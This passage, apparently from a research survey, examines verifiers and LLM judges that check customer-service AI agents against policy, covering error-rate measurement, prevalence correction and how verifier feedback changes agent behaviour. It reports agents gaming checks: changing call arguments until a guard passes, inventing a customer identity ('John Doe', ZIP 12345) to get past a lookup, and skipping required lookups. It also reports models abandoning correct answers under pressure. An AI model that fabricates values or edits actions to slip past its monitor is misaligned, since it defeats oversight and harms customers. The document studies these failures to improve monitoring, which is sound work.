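The range of 27% to 78% also includes problems other than forbidden actions. In the airline runs that the researchers reviewed, 24% to 35% of the problems were actions that broke the policy, and another 26% to 48% were false statements about it. A verifier that checks only mutating calls would miss the false statements.

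Scoring by the final database can also wrongly fail an agent. Cao and colleagues found tasks in which the agent took a legitimate alternative route and lost the point because the database had changed. In a few other runs, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not act and the run passed by accident.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) measures only whether the agent looked up the facts it needed before changing a record. Suppose a customer asks to cancel, saying they booked this morning, and the agent cancels without checking the booking date. If the customer told the truth, the outcome is correct, but a customer who lied could have obtained a forbidden cancellation in the same way.

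To find these cases, the researchers reuse the guards that ToolGuard generates from the policy. Their method works on finished conversations:

1. It takes each mutating call and runs the guard code for that tool.
2. Whenever the guard looks up a fact, the method searches the earlier conversation for the same lookup or another one that would have returned the same fact.
3. If it finds neither, it records a near miss.

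This method produced the 8% to 17% that Im cites, which is the share of conversations with a mutating call that contained a near miss even though the final database was correct. The share varies with the agent's model. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand to test the search step. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched those labels perfectly, while code written by GPT-5.1-Codex raised many false alarms.

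The method deliberately leaves out rules about the customer's confirmation, so a conversation with no near miss can still contain an unconfirmed booking. Kang and colleagues count only 14 of the 43 airline requirements as depending on an earlier lookup.

Near-miss rates also depend heavily on which runs are counted, enough to change whether a verifier appears to help or do harm. Kang and colleagues report the rate per executed change for GPT 5.4 on airline action tasks. With PolicyGuard, the rate was lower across all runs (29.1%, compared with 33.8% without a verifier) but higher across successful runs only (32.5%, compared with 25.4%).

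The measure failed in telecom. It gave a rate of 0% for the unguarded agent, PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide, because lookups cannot capture a price confirmation or the order of repairs on the customer's phone. The hand-written rules about the order of events, described earlier, distinguished the three systems. By those rules, PolicyGuard did slightly worse than the unguarded agent, although it reached the right outcome in 88 of 160 runs, compared with 79 for the unguarded agent.

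### Building a test set of turns

An organisation that wants to know its verifier's error rates therefore needs labels for individual turns. It could build the test set as follows:

1. List the policy's rules separately and write down when each one applies. The confirmation rule applies whenever the agent proposes a mutating call. The rule against unprompted compensation applies whenever the agent is about to offer some.
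2. Sample turns at which each rule applies. Include turns that the verifier passed, turns that it blocked, and turns at which the software never called it.
3. Show two people the policy and the conversation up to that turn, but not the verifier's verdict or what happened next. Each of them labels the step as compliant, a violation or unclear.
4. Have the two people discuss their disagreements. Keep the cases that remain unclear in a separate group, because they measure the policy's ambiguity more than the verifier's accuracy.
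5. Add pairs of conversations that differ only in the fact that decides the case.

The labels have to be very accurate when violations are rare. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 turns are violations and that the verifier catches 190 of them, for a recall of 95%. If the labellers wrongly mark just 1% of the 9,800 compliant turns as violations, they add 98 false ones. A verifier that passes 95% of compliant turns will flag only about 5 of those 98. The labelling errors alone therefore lower its measured recall to 195 of 298, or 65%. Rechecking every turn that anyone labelled a violation would remove most of this error, and in this example that means only about 300 turns.

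The paired cases test whether the verifier relies on the right evidence. An editor can replace a customer's "yes, go ahead" with "let me think about it", or change the booking time in a lookup result from 20 hours ago to 30 hours ago. The rest of the conversation has to stay consistent with the edit. If the agent still thanks the customer for confirming, the conversation contradicts itself.

A pair should count as correct only if the verifier passes the compliant version and blocks the violating one. A verifier that blocks everything gets half of the individual conversations right but none of the pairs. Pairs can help measure recall and specificity, but not how often the agent breaks the policy in real service, because half of the cases are violations by design.

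Blocked calls need a separate review. Kang and colleagues did not report precision for PolicyGuard because a blocked call never runs, which leaves no outcome to examine. Their software also deletes each blocked call from the conversation transcript and keeps it only in the verifier's log. A sample of calls from the transcripts would therefore miss all 109 blocks among GPT 5.4's 247 proposed changes.

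The reviewer has to judge a blocked call from what came before it. Running the call on a copy of the database can show whether the booking software would have rejected it, but not whether the customer had agreed to it. Repeated blocks of the same call also need to be grouped, or one disagreement between the agent and the verifier could count as nine errors.

### A judge with 90% recall and 24% precision

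Checking a judge against human labels can show that it is almost useless even when it catches nearly every violation. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a simulated flight-booking service with 20 rules and trained models to play customers who provoke violations. Code checked 16 of the rules. For the other four, a language model judged whether the agent had mentioned premium options, suggested a return flight, obtained explicit confirmation before changing a record, and kept internal pricing codes secret.

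The judge read the rule, the relevant part of the conversation and the tool results. When the researchers ran it repeatedly on 50 conversations, it gave the same label more than 90% of the time. Two of the researchers then independently labelled 208 cases from 85 conversations and disagreed about only one. For the other 207, the judge compared with the human labels like this:

| | People found a violation | People found none | Total |
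|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged a violation | 38 | 121 | 159 |
| Judge cleared the case | 4 | 44 | 48 |
| Total | 42 | 165 | 207 |

The main error measures follow from the table:

- Recall is 38 of 42, or 90%.
- Specificity is 44 of 165, or 27%.
- Precision is 38 of 159, or 24%.
- Overall agreement is 82 of 207, or 39.6%.

That agreement is barely better than chance, as Cohen's kappa shows. The judge flagged 76.8% of the cases and the people 20.3%. If both had given out their labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed on

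0.768 × 0.203 + 0.232 × 0.797 = 0.341

of the cases. Kappa is the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

(0.396 − 0.341) / (1 − 0.341) ≈ 0.08.

Recall alone doesn't show how often a judge flags compliant cases, and a judge can raise its recall by flagging more of everything. A judge that flagged every case would have a recall of 100%, and one that flagged a random 77% of cases would have an expected recall of 77%. The PROBE judge flagged 90% of the violations but also 73% of the compliant cases, so a flag was weak evidence that the agent had broken a rule.

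Precision in the sample also varied widely between rules, which the pooled figures don't show. It was 65% for mentioning premium options, 18% for keeping pricing codes secret, 12% for suggesting a return flight and 0% for obtaining confirmation. The agent in these tests almost never tried to change a record, so there was rarely anything for the customer to confirm.

The judge's consistency had not revealed this, since a model that misreads a rule the same way every time is perfectly consistent. Mishra and colleagues labelled one rule at a time, which probably makes agreement easier than judging whole conversations, as Im's annotators did. Im's annotators often disagreed, but the two studies also differed in their rules and labellers.

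This judge saw only part of each conversation, and the customers were often adversarial models, so its error rates are not an estimate for a verifier like PolicyGuard's. Both labellers also co-wrote the paper. The result still shows why developers need to measure a judge's specificity before they rely on its flags or use them as a training signal (see "Training the agent on the verifier's verdicts").

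### When violations are rare

Precision depends on how often the agent breaks the policy, as the imaginary booking verifier showed earlier. Write s for recall, c for specificity and π for the share of turns that are violations. The precision is then

sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)).

Suppose the verifier's recall and specificity are both 95% and violations occur on 2% of turns. In 10,000 turns, the verifier flags 190 of the 200 violations. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 compliant turns, which adds 490 false flags. So 190 of its 680 flags, or 28%, are correct.

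Catching all 200 violations would raise precision only to 29%. At the original recall, specificity would have to reach about 98.1% for half of the flags to be right, and about 99.8% for nine in ten to be right. When violations are this rare, a judge with the error rates measured in PROBE would be right in only about one of every 40 flags.

A precision figure therefore applies only to a particular rate of violations. The 95% verifier would have a precision of 95% on the paired test set described above, because half the cases there are violations, but only 28% in deployment. Recall and specificity carry over better, but they can also change if the real cases are harder or involve a different mix of rules.

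### Correcting a measured violation rate

An organisation may also want to know how often its agent breaks the policy, for example to compare two versions of the agent. The share of turns the verifier flags is a poor estimate of this rate. In the example above, the verifier flags 6.8% of turns, but the agent breaks the policy in 2%.

If recall and specificity are known, a standard formula corrects the flagged share. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation for language-model judges. Let p be the share of turns that the verifier flags. These flags consist of the violations it catches and the compliant turns it wrongly flags:

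p = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

For the 95% verifier, this is (0.068 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.018 / 0.9 = 0.02, the true rate.

The denominator, s + c − 1, is called Youden's J. It equals the share of violations the verifier flags minus the share of compliant turns it flags. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that flags at random has a J of 0, which makes the formula divide by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore lists better-than-random judging as an assumption of the method. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a small J makes the correction unstable and can greatly widen its interval.

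The PROBE judge has a J of only 0.171. Suppose it flagged 70% of a new batch of cases. The corrected violation rate would be

(0.70 + 0.267 − 1) / 0.171 ≈ −0.19,

or minus 19%, which is impossible. If it flagged 95%, the corrected rate would be about 126%. Only flagged shares between roughly 73% and 90% give a possible answer, and within that range each extra point of flags adds almost 6 points to the estimate. Cutting off the result at 0% or 100% would make it look reasonable without adding any information.

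An impossible value, such as a negative violation rate, can come from chance or from a change in the judge's error rates. The 95% interval for the PROBE judge's specificity runs from about 21% to 34%. If the other figures stay fixed, the original sample's estimated violation rate would change from 20% to about −24% at the lower end of that interval and to about 44% at the upper end.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents that had a recall of about 20% and reported no failures in one batch. It argues that nobody can bound the true failure rate in such a batch without independent human data. If human labels had shown a recall of 20% per turn, zero flags in 1,000 independent turns would make a violation rate above about 1.5% unlikely, provided that recall held for the kinds of violation in that batch.

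The 20% in that paper was also the share of failure patterns the judge recognized, but the formula needs the share of violating turns it recognized. A pattern that occurs 50 times counts once by the first measure and 50 times by the second. *Catching One in Five* therefore treats its corrected figures as rough illustrations.

Correction also assumes that the error rates come from a representative sample. Suppose a verifier passes 99% of compliant turns under the passenger limit and 80% under the confirmation rule. A test set with equal numbers of each gives a specificity of 89.5%. If 90% of the compliant turns in service fall under the confirmation rule, the specificity in service is 81.9%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes this point about online content, where a labeller's errors may be more common on widely seen items. A team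 that oversamples rare rules has to reweight its results to match how often each rule applies in service.

There is an alternative that does not divide by J. A method called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also covers, starts from the violation rate that people found in a labelled sample. It then adjusts that rate by a fraction λ of the difference between the flagged share in the new batch and the flagged share in the labelled sample:

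estimate = human-labelled rate + λ × (new flagged share − labelled sample's flagged share).

PPI++ sets λ to minimize the estimate's variance, so a judge whose flags carry little information has little effect on the estimate. For the PROBE judge and a large new batch, λ would be about 0.16. If the flagged share rose from 76.8% to 80%, the estimate would rise from 20.3% to about 20.8% with PPI++ and to about 39% with the Rogan–Gladen formula.

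PPI++ needs a labelled sample from the same population as the new batch, so it suits a team that labels some of each month's conversations. Rogan–Gladen needs only the verifier's recall and specificity to stay stable, so a team could in principle reuse one set of labels for several agents. Reusing them is risky if a new agent breaks the rules in ways that are harder to detect.

### Deciding which turns to label

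The best sample of turns to label depends on what the organisation wants to estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes choosing the mix of positive and negative cases in the labelled set to shorten the confidence interval around the corrected rate. When violations are rare, that means labelling mostly compliant turns.

The reason is visible in the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

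[Var(p) + (1 − π)² Var(c) + π² Var(s)] / J².

Here Var(p), Var(c) and Var(s) are the variances of the estimated flagged share, specificity and recall. At a violation rate of 2%, the weight on the specificity term is 0.98² and the weight on the recall term is 0.02². The recall weight is about 2,400 times smaller because an error in recall affects only the violations, while an error in specificity affects almost every turn. If recall and specificity are similar, the best split is about 49 compliant turns for every violation.

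Correcting for the verifier's errors can require many labels. If the team measures the 95% verifier's specificity on 500 compliant turns, the uncertainty in that measurement alone gives the corrected violation rate of 2% a margin of about 2.1 points either way, so the interval includes zero. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 8,700 compliant turns. People could achieve the same margin by labelling about 3,000 random turns without the verifier. The correction saves work only if the team can reuse the measured error rates or has a verifier with higher specificity.

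Measuring recall requires the opposite emphasis, because recall depends only on violations. In the example with 10,000 turns, the verifier clears 9,320 turns, including 10 missed violations, and its true recall is 95%. More than half the time, a random sample of 500 cleared turns would contain none of those 10, and the team would conclude that recall was 100%. If the sample contained two, the team would estimate recall at about 84%.

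Edited conversations can supply enough violations, but they may be easier to judge than real ones and may leave out mistakes that the agent and verifier share. A sensible test set therefore combines edited pairs with real violations by the same agent, with recall reported separately for each group. Random turns from ordinary service can be used to estimate specificity.

### How much a perfect score proves

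With GPT 5.4, PolicyGuard blocked all 14 attempts on refusal tasks, a measured recall of 100%. Even if all 14 labels are right, the 95% interval that Kang and colleagues report runs from 79% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually refused without proposing a change, so it made only 4 attempts, of which the verifier caught 3 (95% interval 30% to 95%). With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it caught 18 of 19 (75% to 99%). These results cannot show that the verifier is more accurate with one model than another.

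Showing that a verifier rarely misses violations takes far more cases. If it misses 1% of them, the chance that it catches all of n independent violations is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. A team therefore needs about 300 violations with no misses before it can say, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%. If the verifier misses one, the team needs about 470. If violations occur on 2% of turns, the team would have to sample about 15,000 turns at random to get about 300 violations.

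These calculations assume that cases are independent, but turns from the same conversation are not. If the verifier misunderstands what a customer said at the start, it may make the same mistake five times. The 14 blocked calls also came from repeated runs of the same 24 tasks, so the published interval probably understates the uncertainty.

The approximation used earlier for panels of judges applies here too. It divides the number of turns by

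1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of turns per conversation and ρ is the correlation between the verifier's errors within a conversation. Suppose the 300 violations come from 60 conversations with five in each, and ρ is 0.5. The divisor is 3, so the sample is worth about 100 independent violations. A perfect score then supports a miss rate below 3%, not 1%.

For corrected violation rates, a team can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole conversations, a method called the cluster bootstrap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it in a study of peer review, where GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. The study resamples whole research papers, since comments on the same paper are related. Applied to a verifier, the procedure would be:

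1. Draw conversations at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample. Keep all the turns from each conversation drawn.
2. Calculate the share of turns that the verifier flagged.
3. Draw new values for recall and specificity that reflect the uncertainty in the labelled test set.
4. Apply the Rogan–Gladen formula and record the result.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

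When a benchmark runs each task several times, the team should draw whole tasks instead, because repeated runs share a customer script and a difficult rule. If the labelled test set has several turns from each conversation, step 3 should also resample whole conversations.

The bootstrap fails when the verifier has made no errors. Every resample of 300 caught violations also has a recall of 100%, so the interval has no width. The team also can't estimate from these data how strongly errors cluster within conversations. A cautious team can then count each conversation as one observation. Sixty conversations without a miss support the conclusion that the verifier misses violations in fewer than about 5% of conversations, however many violations each one contains.

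## How feedback enters the agent's context and changes what it does

A verifier can affect the agent by stopping a call and by adding text to the agent's context, which is everything the model reads before it produces its next step. The added text can change the agent's behaviour in unintended ways even when the verdict is right.

### From a silent log to guidance at every turn

Developers can deliver the same verdict with more or less text. For the unconfirmed booking, the options look like this:

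| Delivery | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Log only | Nothing, and the booking goes through |
| Bare block | A notice that the call did not run |
| Fixed error text | A prewritten message that is the same for every customer |
| Specific remediation message | A few sentences naming the flight, price and card to confirm |
| Guidance before every turn | The next step of the procedure, even if the agent has made no mistake |

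Verifier output that is only logged, and never sent to the agent, cannot distort the agent's behaviour or prevent a violation. The methods further down the table give the agent more help when the verifier is right and more bad advice when it is wrong. PolicyGuard sends specific messages, and PolicyGuide gives guidance after every customer message. Kang and colleagues classify ToolGuard's messages as fixed text.

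Developers also have to decide how long feedback stays in the agent's context. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic model that reviews a coding agent's work during the task. The critic runs every few turns and after events such as a repeated failure or a claim that the work is finished. In nearly all settings, it proposed a correction in fewer than a third of its reviews, and a separate audit could still reject the proposal.

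An accepted correction reaches the agent as a note containing guidance and a fixed test of whether the problem is solved. Only one note can be open at a time. The note keeps its original place in the context, so the agent reads it as advice from a few turns ago rather than as a new order at every step. The software removes the note once there is evidence that the agent has solved the problem.

### What PolicyGuard's record leaves out

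PolicyGuard's software deletes each blocked call from the trajectory (the recorded conversation) and keeps it only in the verifier's log. The agent still receives the remediation message as an error from the tool it tried to call, but the software never adds that message to the trajectory.

After the verifier blocks the unconfirmed booking, the trajectory shows the agent summarizing the booking and asking for a "yes", apparently on its own initiative. An auditor could therefore credit the agent with a step that the verifier prompted. Contamination is just as hard to trace. If a false block makes the agent ask about insurance a second time, the trajectory shows the repeated question but not its cause. ToolGuard's blocks are easier to find because they stay in the record as tool results that begin with "POLICY VIOLATION:".

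An auditor has to combine the trajectory with the verifier's log to trace PolicyGuard's influence. Kang and colleagues also correct conversation length by adding one turn for each block, because the deleted proposals would otherwise make guarded conversations look shorter than they were.

The deletion may also affect the verifier. In the published outline of the code, the verifier reads the trajectory, so when the agent tries again, the verifier's input apparently omits its earlier block and message. Its feedback on the second attempt could then call for different changes from its feedback on the first. A complete record would contain every proposal, verdict and message, with labels that let the software show the agent, the verifier and the auditor only what each needs.

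### Repeating a call that failed

Most agent software leaves a failed call in the context and adds the error message after it, on the assumption that the model will then try something else. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this assumption on six open models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

The main test used a simulated office with 12 tools. Each test item stopped just before a faulty call, such as one with a missing argument. Gumaan measured how likely the model was to write that call, then added the call and its error message to the context and measured again. If C is the original context, a the failed call and o the error message, the corrective gain is

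G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, o).

A positive G means that the record of the failure made the model less likely to repeat the call. If the probability of the call was 1% before the failure and 3% afterwards, G is ln 0.01 − ln 0.03, or about −1.10, so the feedback made the model more likely to repeat the call.

G was negative for all six models, and on at least 90% of the items for each. On average, the record multiplied the odds of each token in the failed call by about 2.8. In a choice between four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The correct call shared most of its text with the failed one, so its probability also rose, but by much less.

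Gumaan also calculated that if the models always chose the most likely next token, they would reproduce the failed call exactly on 19% of items, compared with none before the failure. The rate ranged from 43% for the smallest model to zero for two of the larger ones.

The model might be misreading the error, or it might simply be copying text it has just seen. To separate the two, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." If n is that reply, then

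−G = [log P(a | C, a, n) − log P(a | C)] + [log P(a | C, a, o) − log P(a | C, a, n)].

The first bracket measures copying, the effect of having the call in the context at all. The second measures meaning, the effect of learning that the call failed. In the example, suppose the probability after the neutral reply was 2.5%. Copying then contributes ln 2.5, or 0.92, and meaning contributes ln(3/2.5), or 0.18. Copying therefore accounts for 83% of the total, the same share Gumaan reports.

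The error message itself made repetition slightly more likely in the office test, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again, and slightly less likely in a second test with faulty Python programs. Copying had a much stronger effect than the error message in both tests.

Shortening the error message, lengthening it with a hint, and adding an instruction not to repeat failed calls each left the probability of repetition about the same. Quoting the failed call inside the error message made repetition more likely. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

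Gumaan then let one model with 0.5 billion parameters work freely on 24 tasks:

| What the software did after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 42% | 31% |
| Kept both and told the model not to repeat calls | 58% | 24% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 33% | 16% |
| Deleted the failed attempt | 33% | 80% |
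| Kept both but prevented exact repeats | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the failed attempt produced the most repetition, because it returned the model to the same context, and this model always chose the most likely next token, so it wrote the same call again. Preventing repeats did not help it solve more tasks. The instruction not to repeat raised its success rate by 17 points (95% confidence interval 4 to 33), although it did not clearly reduce repetition. Gumaan does not claim to know why.

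These results may not apply to the much larger models that companies use as agents, because the larger model in each family showed a weaker effect. A trend line through the six models puts the effect at zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan warns against treating the estimate as a threshold.

The failed calls in this study were also wrong, whereas a call that a verifier blocks may become right later. Once the customer agrees to the Seattle booking, the agent has to propose the same call again. A permanent ban on repeating blocked calls would therefore stop a compliant booking, but a ban that ended after the customer's next message or a new lookup would not.

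### Changing the call until it passes

An agent can also respond to a block by changing the call instead of meeting the requirement. For example, if a guard rejects a payment because the gift card's balance is too low, the agent might switch to the customer's credit card without asking.

The evidence for this is indirect. In the airline experiments, agents skipped required lookups more often with ToolGuard than with no guard (rates are given below). Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents changed arguments until the code accepted them, but they do not report tracing individual retries.

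Some models invent a value to get past a check. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated retail customer who was reluctant to share identifying details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345, the software accepted the invented identity, and the run counted as a success. No verifier was involved, so this case is not contamination, but feedback from a verifier telling the agent to identify the customer first could lead it to invent an identity in the same way.

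### Giving up a correct answer

A false block can make an agent abandon a correct course of action, as in the task where the verifier rejected a clear "yes". Studies of question answering isolate this effect by challenging models on answers known to be right.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model answered correctly, a simulated user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" On average across four question sets, the models gave up 17% to 74% of their correct answers, depending on the model.

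Models also need to accept valid corrections. When a model's first answer was wrong and it received a reference note with relevant evidence, it corrected itself 54% to 64% of the time. When the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, it did so 40% to 56% of the time. The apparent source of a correction therefore affects whether models accept it, although none of these messages came from a verifier.

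Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B dropped correct answers 33 percentage points less often after training, but it also accepted valid corrections from the note 54 points less often. Three of the four models showed a similar trade-off on three of the four question sets. The fourth model, which had dropped correct answers least often before training, dropped them more often afterwards.

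Training for both goals at once reduced the problem but did not remove it. The two behaviours depended on many of the same model components, which may explain why training one affected the other. An agent trained to resist false blocks could therefore become worse at accepting correct ones.

The wording of the criticism may also matter. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) asked models questions about cause and effect, then either asked "Are you sure?" or criticized the reasoning, for example by naming a third factor the model had ignored. GPT-5.2 corrected 25% of its wrong answers after the bare question and 78% after a critique that also indicated the answer was wrong. The bare question also made it change about 20% of its correct answers.

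Telling the model it was wrong seems to cause much of the harm that critiques do to correct answers. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 changed none of their correct answers in about 300 tests when critiques left that statement out, but changed 10% to 31% when critiques included it. Leaving it out also led to fewer corrections of wrong answers.

In a smaller repeat, models changed 4 of 49 correct answers after the bare question and none of 49 after a critique without the cue. The difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.12), and zero changes in 49 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Some weaker models did worse overall after authoritative criticism.

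A block always implies that the agent was wrong, but the verifier could name the missing evidence instead of issuing a general rebuke, for example "The conversation contains no summary of the full booking." The agent would then have a specific claim to check. However, PolicyGuard gives the agent no way to reply to the verifier, so an agent that finds the summary can only propose the call again or follow the verifier's feedback.

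### Following wrong or unnecessary instructions

Specific messages from the verifier help only if they are correct and the agent needs them. In ten of PolicyGuide's telecom failures, the verifier instructed the agent to transfer the customer to a human even though the policy included a way to fix the problem.

A wrong instruction from the verifier can be mistaken for a success. Sah and colleagues describe an airline conversation in which the agent tried to change a flight before identifying the customer. The verifier told it to identify the customer by passport, or by email address and ZIP code. The agent obtained the details and completed the task, which the researchers present as the loop working as intended. But none of the 43 airline requirements that Kang and colleagues list mentions any of these details. The policy requires the customer's user ID, so the verifier may have enforced a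 rule that did not exist.

Mei and colleagues examined how four coding agent models of different strengths respond to such messages, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the main critic. The stronger models acted on the critic's notes almost immediately and solved most of the problems the notes described. With the critic, they also solved more of the tasks they had never solved alone, but they failed more often on tasks they had always solved alone.

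One possible explanation, according to Mei and colleagues, is that stronger models act on notes more readily, whether or not the notes are needed. They did not test this directly. Some of the new failures could also be chance, because a model that solves a task in a few runs can still fail the next one. ("Testing whether intervention helps more than it harms" covers how to measure the net effect.)

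In several published cases, the agent ran a command or a test exactly as the critic had written it. The commands were useful, but an agent that copies them without checking could also run a harmful one.

Mei and colleagues therefore had the critic model audit each proposed note before the agent saw it, and audit each claim that a problem was solved. Removing both audits reduced the critic's benefit on all three coding benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the gain in tasks solved fell from 7.9 to 2.6 percentage points. A customer-service verifier could use a similar check before sending a remediation message, though this would require another model call.

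An agent can also follow a correct instruction without solving the problem. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, edited its code after a note about as often as a stronger model, Muse Glimmer 30B. But it resolved only about half of its notes about misread requirements and faulty logic, while Muse Glimmer resolved most of its notes. In customer service, an agent told to confirm a booking might ask "Shall I go ahead?" without first listing the price and the card, so the booking would still break the policy even though the agent followed the instruction.

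### Leaning on the verifier

An agent might check the policy less carefully if it expects the verifier to catch its mistakes. This is the least studied kind of contamination, and none of the experiments described here measures it directly.

In one case from Mei and colleagues, the critic did part of the agent's job. The agent had marked its task as complete without successfully testing the main function. The critic then supplied a useful test script, which the agent ran unchanged before finishing.

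In the airline experiments, GPT 5.4 proposed 247 changes with PolicyGuard and 153 without it. PolicyGuard blocked 109 of the 247 proposals, and many of the others were probably retries, so the increase does not necessarily mean the agent was more careless. The totals cannot show whether it had started to rely on the verifier.

A direct test could use conversations with two separate requests. Unless its instructions mention the verifier, the agent can learn about it only from messages in the same conversation. In one version, the verifier would correct a mistake the agent made on the first request. The other version would start from a conversation in which the agent never made that mistake. Researchers would then compare the agent's first proposal for the second request in each version. More violations after the correction would suggest that the agent was relying on the verifier, while fewer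 would suggest that it had learned from the correction.

### The Verifier Tax

Sah and colleagues measured the combined effect of blocking and feedback in 2,970 runs of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. The figures match those of an experiment mentioned earlier, from the survey by Dantas and colleagues. The original study also includes results without a verifier, which show how much of the failure came from the blocking.

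The agents were two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three setups:

- In the basic setup, the model acted with no checks.
- In Triad, the same model also planned each step and checked it for general errors.
- Triad-Safety added explicit policy rules to the checker's instructions.

After a rejection, the agent received the verifier's critique and could revise its proposed step. If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the software accepted the last one so that the conversation could continue. A program then searched each run for violations, including missing authentication, missing consent and made-up identifiers. A run counted as a safe success if it reached the right result without any violations.

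The table compares the basic setup with Triad-Safety:

| Model and domain | Success, basic | Success, Triad-Safety | Safe success, basic | Safe success, Triad-Safety | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
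| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

The highest safe success rate in the study was 5.3%, for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks with Triad. Rates were between 0% and 2.6% without the verifier, so it did not cause the low rates, but it did not raise them much either. The added planning and checking at least doubled the number of tokens the agent used. The study does not separate the tokens used for planning from those used for checking.

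Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant proposals and conclude that agents rarely recover after a block. The 94% figure is hard to reconcile with the table. In retail, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 21.5% of runs with Triad-Safety, and almost all of those runs still contained a violation. Forced acceptance after three rejections in a row cannot explain this, because only 28 runs in the whole study reached that point. The verifier apparently passed most of these violations, so 94% cannot be its recall on the violations that the program found.

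Many of those violations were made-up identifiers, which a verifier can easily miss because they look like any other argument. Sah and colleagues suggest a program that rejects an identifier unless it came from an earlier tool result. The program would also have to accept values the customer supplied, such as a user ID.

The agent seldom got stuck on the same step after a rejection. In more than 95% of cases, the verifier did not reject the agent's next proposal. Runs with a rejection but no software error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither and 7.7% for runs with both. Harder tasks probably produce more rejections and errors, so these gaps may overstate the harm rejections caused.

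### Fixed and specific messages compared

Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard's specific messages with ToolGuard's fixed ones on the 26 airline action tasks, with four runs of each. Both guards lengthened the conversations, which averaged 18 to 23 turns without one. The last two columns divide the extra turns by the number of blocks:

| Agent | Extra turns per run, ToolGuard | Extra turns per run, PolicyGuard | Extra turns per block, ToolGuard | Extra turns per block, PolicyGuard |
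|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

Kang and colleagues say PolicyGuard's conversations are shorter because its messages name the missing step, while ToolGuard's fixed error messages lead the agent to retry without knowing what to correct. The number of turns added per block supports this explanation only for Gemini. With GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each block added about as many turns under either guard, and PolicyGuard's conversations were shorter because it blocked less often. Clearer messages may still have helped by preventing repeated blocks, but so may more accurate verdicts, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

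The agents also skipped fewer lookups with PolicyGuard. These are the shares of completed changes on action tasks that the agent made without a required lookup:

| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 33.8% | 38.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.7% | 35.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.5% | 22.2% | 15.9% |

These rates leave out blocked calls, so a guard can improve its figure by blocking calls that skipped a lookup, even if the agent is no more careful. ToolGuard's figures also rest on fewer than 60 completed changes per agent. Because ToolGuard's code looks up facts itself, it may have checked some of the facts the agent didn't check.

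PolicyGuard was also much cheaper than the setups Sah and colleagues tested. It raised the total cost of the airline runs by 21% with GPT 5.4 and about 7% with the other two agents, though tasks took 40% to 66% longer on average.

The two studies appear to contradict each other. Sah and colleagues present their results as evidence for specific remediation over simple blocking, but their agents already received a critique after each rejection. A difference in whether the verifier explained its blocks therefore cannot be the main reason for the apparent contradiction.

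The contrast comes partly from the scoring. Ordinary success hardly changed in *The Verifier Tax*. It was already only about 5% for GLM-4-9B in retail, but in the other three cases the success rate is very low only after the researchers remove runs with violations. PolicyGuard's main results don't remove such runs. If they did, its success rate would also fall, because many of GPT 5.4's completed changes followed a skipped lookup.

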